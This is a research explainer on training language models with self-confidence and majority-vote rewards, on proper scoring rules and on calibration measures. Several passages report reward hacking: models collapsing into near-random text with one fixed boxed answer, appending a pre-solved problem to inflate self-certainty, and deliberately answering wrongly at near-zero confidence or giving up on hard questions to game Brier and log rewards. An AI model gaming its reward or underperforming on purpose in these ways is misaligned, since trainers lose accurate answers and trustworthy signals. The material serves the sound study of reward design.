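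The example treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can improve its answers to others. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy after training exceeded that of the original model's majority votes, which would be the ceiling if questions didn't affect each other. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained separately on each of six problems where its most confident reply was mostly wrong, and each time its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Sharpening had strengthened a mistake on the training problem but also correct, hesitant answers to the unseen ones.

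### How much of the early gain is formatting

Part of the improvement comes from learning to finish replies and box the answers, which has little to do with mathematics. Graders usually look for the final answer in a marked box, and a pretrained model often leaves the box out or reaches the length limit first. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty and sorted its MATH500 replies by correctness and format.

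| Training step | Correct, in the right format | Correct, in the wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 steps, but the number of correct answers in any format didn't rise at all. Twenty steps later the model had lost 28 correct answers. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which is its count of wrong answers.)

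*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tests this explanation by training the same models with a reward for correct format alone. The format reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.2% to 77.4%, while the entropy reward raised it to 82.3%, so formatting can't account for the whole gain in that case. The evidence is weaker for questions the models hadn't trained on. Only one of the five question sets, the school-level GSM8K, had separate training problems, and there the entropy reward did better than the format reward for three of the six models and worse for the other three.

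Instruction-tuned models have less to gain from better formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on self-certainty, its accuracy on MATH500 declined from the start, dropping from 63.6% to 49.6% after 80 steps. The decline isn't universal, since Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of reward to raise a similar Llama model's accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6%.

### What happens with longer training

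Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on three other competition sets roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which gets the full reward because all the samples agree.

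*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two replies from such a model, a Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions, at step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution, and the other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both replies, the model reaches the correct result in its reasoning (68.4 grams for the sucrose question) but then puts 0 in the answer box. Every sampled reply did the same, so the reward was 1.0.

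Other rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies too short, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1.
- Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict and pulls the average entropy down.
- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly.

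They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and strength of the penalty for change. Nearly all settings ended in decline, and the most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps.

Zhao and colleagues report a more favorable result for self-certainty. Their model held its peak accuracy through two passes over the training problems, while a model trained on entropy declined. But one pass took only 58 steps, so the run may have ended before accuracy began to fall. Training settings also matter. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, reward and training problems, but accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% by step 20 and then fell to 45.4% by step 80. Zhao and colleagues also saw a 7-billion-parameter model deteriorate until they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a third of its original value. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,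 which its developers had trained heavily on mathematics, kept improving throughout.

Wrong majority answers seem to be the main cause of collapse under majority voting. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the share of correct majority answers kept falling before performance broke down, and that training stayed stable when the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong ones. The amount of data also matters. In He and colleagues' 600-step runs, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Accuracy on other competition problems improved even when they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. Their explanation is that a model can memorize a few answers without changing much else, whereas thousands of fresh problems push it toward a shortcut that works on all of them. This would also explain why TTRL, which trains on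 small test sets, looks safer than training with the same reward on a large collection.

The damage doesn't always spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) finds that models trained by majority voting on mathematics did about as well on code and general-knowledge tests after the collapse as before it, probably because the shortcut affected the final answer and left the reasoning largely intact. Rewards for certainty or low entropy concentrate probability on a few tokens throughout the response, so the collapse they cause does more damage to other tasks.

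Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They trained on the third of the problems that were easiest for the model, which delayed the collapse.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, which gave similar accuracy and much more stable training.

The last result seems to conflict with an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which a fixed copy of the original model scored the replies for self-certainty. Around step 100, the model being trained began to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because extra text can change the score a fixed model gives a reply, but not whether the reply matches a stored answer, even if that answer is wrong.

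Work on safeguards has continued in 2026. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between replies to make the gains last. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacked a formal account of when majority answers are reliable enough to train on.

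### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration in these studies

These studies mainly report accuracy, and none gives ECE or Brier scores among its main results. Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing confidence. They compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect answers on MATH500 using a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic, divided by the number of pairs, is AUROC. Self-certainty separated the two groups better after training with their method than after training on correctness, and their method also raised self-certainty overall. This is evidence about discrimination, but it can't be used to assess calibration because self-certainty isn't a probability and can't be compared directly with a success rate.

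The result is compatible with sharpening. If training repeatedly doubles the odds the model assigns to its answer on every question, an answer that starts at 0.95 stays ahead of one that starts at 0.6 until both are close to 1. A short training run can therefore preserve the ranking of answers by confidence while making the model far too confident.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* shows average confidence and accuracy rising together during training. That doesn't establish calibration either, because both also rise in the two-answer example, where accuracy goes from 0.52 to 0.60 and confidence from 0.52 to 1.00. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as overconfident late in training, but they infer this from shallower reasoning and from a drop in words such as "but" and "wait". In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in 80 steps.

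For majority voting, calibration can be partly inferred from the training curves. The average reward is the model's output consistency, meaning the average share of samples that agree with the most common answer. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. So when Shafayat and colleagues' reward approached its maximum and accuracy collapsed, the ECE of output consistency must have become very large. The effect on stated confidence remains unknown, since none of these methods has the model state its confidence.

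### Choosing the most confident of several answers

As the example of regressional Goodhart showed, keeping the more confident of two answers inflates average confidence without any training. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate is right half the time and reports a confidence of 0.4 or 0.6 at random. Average confidence is 0.5, the same as accuracy. The most confident of eight candidates reports 0.6 unless all eight report 0.4, which happens once in 256 cases. The selected answer's average confidence is therefore 0.6 − 0.2/256, or about 0.599, but it is still right only half the time.

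ECE is 0.10 both before and after selection, so it doesn't reveal the change. Before selection, answers at 0.6 confidence are overconfident by 0.10, and answers at 0.4 are underconfident by the same amount. Selection removes the underconfident answers that balanced the overconfident ones, so nearly all the remaining errors are overconfidence.

Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. In the summary given by *Valuing Winners* (2026), estimates for the alternatives that a decision-maker selects are systematically too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best of K measured scores overstates its true value on average, if the scores come from fresh measurements and follow a normal distribution:

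overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for K = 8. If σ is 0.1 and half the variance is noise, the best of eight scores is too high by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.42 = 0.07 on average. With no noise, the overstatement is zero. Under the same analysis, multiplying each score's distance from the group average by h² before reporting the score should correct the overstatement.

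Selection does no such harm if each candidate's confidence is calibrated given the scores of all the candidates:

P(zᵢ = 1 | c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) = cᵢ for every candidate i.

The choice depends only on the scores. Given those scores, the winner's chance of being right equals its own confidence, so 80% of winners that report 0.8 are right.

When the most confident of several candidates is selected, the winner can be overconfident even if each candidate is calibrated by itself. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 0.8 chance of success per answer, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.2. The model gives a confidence of 0.65 for 75% of its answers to easy questions and 25% of its answers to hard ones, and 0.35 for the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, because the first group of answers is right 65% of the time and the second 35%. With eight candidates per question, at least one has a confidence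 of 0.65 on practically every easy question and on 90% of the hard ones, so winners with that confidence are right only 52% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling draws all its candidates from one question, so the other scores give information about the question's difficulty that the highest score alone does not. A single 0.65 among seven scores of 0.35 almost certainly belongs to a hard question, where the chance of success is 0.2. If the candidates were answers to unrelated questions, one score would not be evidence about another, and ordinary calibration would be enough.

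Majority voting is also a form of selection. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer gets an average of 64% of the votes in a sample of eight and 55% in a sample of 64. More samples therefore reduce the inflation, unlike in the best-of-eight example, where more candidates increase it. But when the vote is used as a training reward, the update reinforces whichever answer happened to be ahead. The model is then more likely to give that answer in the next vote, and repeated training can make it nearly certain of an answer that first led by chance.

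## Scoring rules and calibration measures as training targets

Rewards for high confidence fail because they don't depend on whether the answers are correct. The Brier score and ECE do, but they behave differently as training targets. For a given set of answers, only the true probabilities achieve the best expected Brier score, while confidence that carries no information about which answers are correct can achieve the best possible ECE.

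### Why the true probability is the best report

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and a model reports a confidence c. The Brier penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is correct and c² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (c − p)² depends on the reported confidence c, and it is zero exactly when c = p. The remainder, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome.

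The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), and its slope with respect to c is (c − p)/(c(1 − c)). The slope is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the expected penalty is again lowest at c = p.

Absolute error, the plain distance between confidence and outcome, looks just as reasonable. But its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c, a straight line in c. If p is above 0.5, the line slopes down and the best report is 1. For p = 0.7, the expected penalties are:

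| Reported confidence | Absolute error | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error is lowest at the median of whatever the model has to predict. For a single outcome the median is 0 or 1, so training on absolute error would teach a model to claim certainty about every answer that is more likely right than wrong. Tan and colleagues point out that one published reward for language models, the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not a proper scoring rule. The smoothing may reduce the problem, because the median of a success rate over many attempts is close to p, the probability of success.

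Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper scoring rule strictly proper if every report other than the true probability has a worse expected score. Training requires a strictly proper rule. A rule that gives 1 point whenever the outcome the forecaster considered more likely occurs is proper, but when the true probability is 0.7, every report above 0.5 scores 0.7 points on average. Such a rule rewards a model no more for reporting 0.7 than for reporting 0.99.

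Rescaling can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Weather forecasters often convert scores into skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

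### The general form of a proper score

All the usual strictly proper rules for yes-or-no events come from a strictly convex function G, one whose graph curves upward everywhere. Leonard Savage described this form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Written as rewards, with G′ for the slope of G, the rule is

reward for a correct answer = G(c) + (1 − c) G′(c)
reward for a wrong answer = G(c) − c G′(c).

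If the true probability is p, the expected reward for reporting confidence c is G(c) + (p − c) G′(c). This is the height at p of the tangent to the graph of G at c. The graph lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals G(p).

The Brier score comes from G(c) = −c(1 − c). With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of G(0.7) = −0.21. A report of 1 has an expected score of −0.30, as in the table, which is the height at 0.7 of the tangent to the graph at 1. The logarithmic score comes from G(c) = c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c).

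The choice of G determines which errors receive the largest penalties. A user might rely on an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold q, losing q by relying on a wrong answer and 1 − q by passing up a correct one. The average of these losses over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 is half the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a user with a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. The exam-style penalty of Kalai and colleagues corresponds to a single threshold.

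A developer who worries mainly about mistakes made with near certainty might therefore prefer the logarithmic score, but its penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence of 1 is infinite. Tan and colleagues mention a language-model project that clips the logarithmic reward, which keeps it finite.

### Calibration and resolution within the Brier score

The Brier score measures more than calibration. Sort N answers by their confidence, and let nₖ answers have confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. With ā for the overall accuracy,

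Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first sum is a calibration error, similar to ECE but with squared gaps. The second is the resolution, which is large if accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. The last term is the variance of the outcomes. This split dates from the work of the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973. Here it is for the ten answers from the introduction, of which five were correct, with accuracies of 0.75, 0.5 and 0 in the three confidence groups:

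| Confidence attached | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1.0 for every answer | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.75, 0.5 and 0 | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.175 |

A model that moved from the second row to the first would improve its Brier score while its calibration got worse, because the gain in resolution outweighs the new calibration error. A falling Brier score during training therefore doesn't prove that calibration is improving.

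Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe calibration error as the part of the loss that the best possible relabeling of the outputs would remove. In the example, relabeling lowers the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.175. Relabeling can't add resolution, which requires information about which answers are right. They used the logarithmic loss to track calibration error and the rest of the loss while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The two parts reached their lowest values at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither.

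### What the guarantee assumes

Propriety concerns a single report on a single event. It carries over to a trained model only under further assumptions:

- The event is fixed. If the model also chooses the answer, it can sometimes get a better score by choosing one that is certain to be wrong.
- The labels are correct. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 chance of passing. The best report is then 0.66.
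- The model has enough capacity to represent the true probabilities, or at least to correct its own systematic errors.
- Training reaches the optimum. The derivation identifies the best report, but an actual training algorithm may stop short of it or move away from it.
- Test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Suppose a model learns to report 0.8 for answers of a certain appearance because 80% of them are right in training. If only half of such answers are right on another subject, the training score gave the model no reason to be more careful there.

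The last assumption can fail even when the subject stays the same. A network that has memorized its training examples gets all of them right, so a confidence of 1 is optimal on those examples but too high on new ones.

### Calibration in models of limited capacity

No practical model can represent the exact probability of every answer. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model with this limitation can be badly miscalibrated even if training on unlimited data reaches the lowest loss the model can achieve.

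Their example uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The only input is x. Half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps. The best-fitting curve rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, and only half of the cases for which it predicts 0.75 belong to class 1.

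Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its average logarithmic penalty would be 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best-fitting curve. Training on the proper loss selects that curve, even though it is miscalibrated, because its better resolution lowers the loss by more than its miscalibration raises it.

The missing condition, which Błasiok and colleagues identify, is that no relabeling of the model's outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it meets this condition. In the example, changing all predictions between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, all lower ones to 0 and all higher ones to 1 would cut the loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Logistic regression cannot make this change to its own output. The condition is much weaker than predicting the true probabilities, since a model can meet it and still make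 many mistakes.

They also prove an approximate version for the Brier score. It uses the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE without bins. This is the largest average of (z − c) × w(c), where z is the outcome and w is any weight between −1 and 1 that changes gradually with c. If "gap" is the most that a gradual relabeling could take off the Brier score, then

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

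If relabeling could improve the Brier score by at most 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. Because the relation is quadratic, a model can still have a considerable calibration error when the possible improvement is too small to notice on a noisy training curve.

Deep networks can represent such relabelings with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect that training a good network on a proper loss will already have made these easy reductions in loss. This part of the argument is heuristic, but it fits the results from image classifiers and language models. Earlier image classifiers memorized small training sets, so their training loss had little room to fall even though they were overconfident on new images. Large language models see most of their pretraining text only once, which keeps their loss on training text close to their loss on new text.

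*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the argument to whole answers. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a pretrained model gives its favorite answer (such as "Paris", in any wording) 70% of the probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of the answer slightly less likely. It would have to do this from the first word, which requires predicting which answer it is about to give. The paper therefore expects pretrained models to be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't expect this after instruction tuning or when the model reasons in writing first.

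Tests that used output consistency to measure confidence supported this in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Of six combinations of model type and answer style, only pretrained models that answered in one word or one sentence were reliably calibrated. Stated confidence should be easier to correct, because a model that writes its confidence last has already seen its own answer and only needs to learn, for example, to write 0.6 where it used to write 0.7. Limited capacity is therefore more likely to reduce resolution than to prevent calibration on familiar questions.

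### ECE rewards uninformative confidence

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. One model gives all 100 a confidence of 0.6. Another gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 12 are right.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The second model is far more useful, because a user who keeps only its confident answers will be right 96% of the time. But the constant 0.6 gets a better ECE. A model trained on ECE alone could reach the optimum by learning its average accuracy and reporting it as its confidence in every answer.

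ECE can penalize a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. Suppose 100 answers have different probabilities of being right, all between 1/3 and 2/3 and averaging 0.5. If ECE treats each confidence value separately, every group contains a single outcome, either 0 or 1. The true probability differs from that outcome by at least 1/3 in every group, so an honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3. Reporting 0.5 for every answer puts them all in one group and lowers the expected ECE to about 0.04. Wider bins reduce the problem, but *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that reporting the average rate gives a lower error than reporting the true probabilities under all previously known calibration measures, including those without bins.

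### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

A forecaster can also become calibrated without knowing even the average rate in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game in which an opponent, Nature, chooses the weather. If the forecaster can't randomize, Nature can keep the forecasts miscalibrated by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. But a forecaster who can randomize can bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired for any sequence of weather.

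*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Suppose forecasts can only be made in steps of 1/k, and Nature has to announce the random rule by which it picks the weather. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest step, which would keep the expected calibration error to at most about 1/k. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference in such a game which side commits first, provided both can randomize. So some randomized forecasting method, using past outcomes but no meteorology, must do equally well without the announcement, whatever the weather turns out to be.

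Calibration is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Suppose it rains every other day.

| Forecast | Calibration error (squared) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 |
| 90% on rainy days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Foster and Hart (2023) use the first two forecasts to show that calibration alone doesn't distinguish useless forecasts from perfect ones. Foster and Vohra add the third, which isn't calibrated but is much more informative than a constant 50%.

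Checking calibration on subsets, such as even and odd days or days after rain, exposes simple patterns, but Foster and Vohra describe forecasting methods that eventually pass any countable list of such checks. They also report a result by Alvaro Sandroni on tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, some forecaster with no knowledge can pass it too.

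Proper scores only partly solve this testing problem. They can show which of two forecasters did better on the same events, but a Brier score of 0.20 on its own could come from a poor forecaster of predictable events or a perfect forecaster of unpredictable ones.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model in use usually gets no such feedback, so it couldn't apply their method directly. But training provides outcomes, and these can adjust the model's confidence without making it any better at telling which answers are right.

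### Measures that reward misreporting

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities at least approximately minimize their expected penalty by reporting them. Common calibration measures, including ECE, fail this test.

Their example repeats a block of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and one that always happens. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. In 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 4, so the honest forecaster has an ECE of about 4/300, or 0.013. A strategic forecaster can reduce this to zero by forecasting 0.5 for the impossible event after heads and for the certain event after tails, so that exactly half of the events forecast at 0.5 happen. But this strategy doubles the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.083 to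 0.167.

Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, but Haghtalab and colleagues note that they don't behave like calibration measures. Correctly forecasting 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin gives an average Brier penalty of 0.25 regardless of the number of tosses, while a calibration measure should approach zero as the tosses increase. Their own measure is the average smooth calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts. Under this measure, forecasters can no longer be sure that a deliberate mistake will cancel an earlier one, and the error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the error from the best strategy.

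Later papers show the limits of such repairs. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that a different measure, U-calibration, also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and that random subsets alone can't prevent this. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* provides an exactly truthful measure, but not for forecasts made one after another with feedback. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure for that setting can be exactly truthful while also giving accurate forecasts a small penalty and inaccurate ones a large penalty, though approximate truthfulness is still possible.

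The coin-toss strategy depends on seeing earlier outcomes, so a model that answers unrelated questions is unlikely to fail this way. The incentive to report the average rate exists even without that feedback and is the greater danger in training.

### Differentiable calibration losses and their successors

Researchers spent several years building calibration measures into training. The image classifiers of the late 2010s were accurate but overconfident, and the usual logarithmic loss made them more overconfident as they memorized their training data. Expected calibration error (ECE) was unsuitable as a loss because it jumps when a prediction's confidence moves from one bin to the next, and ordinary training methods need a loss that changes smoothly.

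Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with comparisons between pairs of the m examples in a batch:

MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢ − cᵢ)(zⱼ − cⱼ) exp(−|cᵢ − cⱼ| / 0.4)

Maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) uses an exponential to give more weight to pairs of answers with similar confidence. If a batch contains a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence and many correct ones near 1, the loss lowers the confidence of the whole group. If every answer in the batch is correct, it raises confidence, as the ordinary loss does.

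MMCE is zero only at perfect calibration, which is why Kumar and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. But a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy also gives zero, so the true probabilities are not the unique optimum. They recognize this problem for ECE, and they add MMCE to the logarithmic loss so that training still rewards telling cases apart. On CIFAR-10, their classifier made 72% of its predictions at 99.7% confidence. Temperature scaling, which corrects confidence after training by rescaling all log-probabilities by one number, left only 40% at about that level.

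*Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) kept the bins but made them overlap, so that each confidence value belongs partly to several bins and the loss changes smoothly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, adding this kind of loss term reduced ECE by 82% and accuracy by 0.7%, both in relative terms.

They also found a flaw in an earlier loss meant to make models certain when right and uncertain when wrong. It weighted confident errors by one minus their confidence. A model could therefore reduce the loss by becoming more confident in those errors, and the networks they trained with it were poorly calibrated. When they prevented training from adjusting confidence through that weight, calibration recovered.

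These methods needed careful tuning. *ESD* (2023) notes that developers had to choose the weight of the added loss and extra settings for the kernels or soft bins. It was also unclear how much the methods improved calibration beyond a simple correction after training. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and others, which found that changing the loss improved calibration before such a correction but not after it. But Karandikar and colleagues found gains that remained after temperature scaling, and better confidence estimates on distorted images.

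A later approach for classifiers separates learning to tell cases apart from calibration. Berta and colleagues stop training when the loss that remains after recalibration is lowest, then correct calibration on held-out data. This lowered the final loss across several kinds of model and data. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses soft-binned ECE for the second step, fitting a correction to a finished classifier. This is less risky than training the network on soft-binned ECE because the correction can't erase what the network has learned about telling cases apart.

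For language models that state their confidence, researchers have largely turned to proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Proper scores suit this training because they can grade each reply separately, whereas ECE is defined only for a collection of replies. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need a reward that changes smoothly, so the original reason for kernels and soft bins no longer applies. But not every recent reward is proper. Tan and colleagues cite one that optimizes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

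Some projects reward only the logarithmic or Brier score and treat accuracy as secondary, whereas Damani and colleagues reward correctness as well.

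## When the model also chooses the answer being scored

A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but a language model that rates its own answer also writes that answer. The model can therefore hack a confidence reward by deliberately writing a wrong answer and reporting near-zero confidence in it.

If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is −p(1 − p) under the Brier score and p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) under the logarithmic score. Both are negative for every p between 0 and 1 and reach their maximum of zero at p = 0 and p = 1. On a hard question, the model can't bring p up to 1, but it can bring p down to 0 by giving a nonsense answer. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each of these rewards alone on four sets of questions, and accuracy ended at about 0.01% or less every time. The models were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE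 close to 0.005, which was also the lowest confidence the setup allowed.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues avoid this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty, R = z − (c − z)². Since the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

This proves both parts of their theorem. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. At that confidence, the expected reward is p², so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. Nonsense with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, but an honest attempt with any chance of success now earns more on average.

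Other scoring rules work if the point for correctness is large enough. Let a correct answer earn λ points, and let S(c, z) be the penalty for confidence c and outcome z. An honest model then expects

V(p) = λp − p S(p, 1) − (1 − p) S(p, 0).

When p rises slightly, the honest report rises with it, but this second change has no first-order effect because the report was already optimal. The slope of V is therefore λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0), and better answers never lower the reward if

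S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The printed proof has a few sign errors, but they don't affect this condition. For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

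### Where deliberate failure starts to pay

One point for a correct answer is enough to discourage deliberate failure only if the Brier penalty has a weight of 1 or less. With weight k, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which is p² for k = 1 and p(2p − 1) for k = 2. The table compares these with a logarithmic penalty of weight 1. Deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

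| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | Correctness and logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At weight 2, an honest attempt earns less than deliberate failure whenever p is below 0.5. The threshold is about 0.65 for the logarithmic penalty. A model trained on such a reward should therefore keep trying on easy questions and give up on hard ones, which is harder to notice than a general collapse.

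Tan and colleagues derive a simple test for rewards of this kind. They require the reward to be proper, and they require an honest model's expected reward to rise, or at least not fall, as its probability of being correct, p, rises. Without the second condition, a model could earn more by deliberately lowering its success rate. For example, a model that can answer correctly with probability 0.2 can make a real attempt a quarter of the time, write nonsense otherwise, and honestly report 0.05 each time. At weight 2, this raises its expected reward from −0.12 to −0.045.

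For a proper reward, the honest model's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p). As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the slope is smallest near zero. It is therefore never negative if f(0) ≥ g(0), meaning that a correct answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as an incorrect one. The Brier reward with weight k has f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so it meets this condition when k ≤ 1. Correctness-only reward also meets it, but gives the model no reason to report one confidence rather than another.

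If confidence can get arbitrarily close to 0, the logarithmic reward fails at any weight, because f(c) has no lower limit. In these experiments, a small enough weight makes it safe, because the model states a whole number n from 0 to 100, which becomes a confidence of (n + 0.5)/101 and so can't go below 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, the expected reward falls as p rises only when p is below 1/203, which is lower than any confidence the model can report.

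Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed bonuses, every reward that passes the test is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' exam-style penalties over different thresholds t. The Brier reward with weight 1 uses weights of 2(1 − t), which emphasize low thresholds. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

### Accuracy by difficulty

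Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small open models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all four question sets, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B on one.

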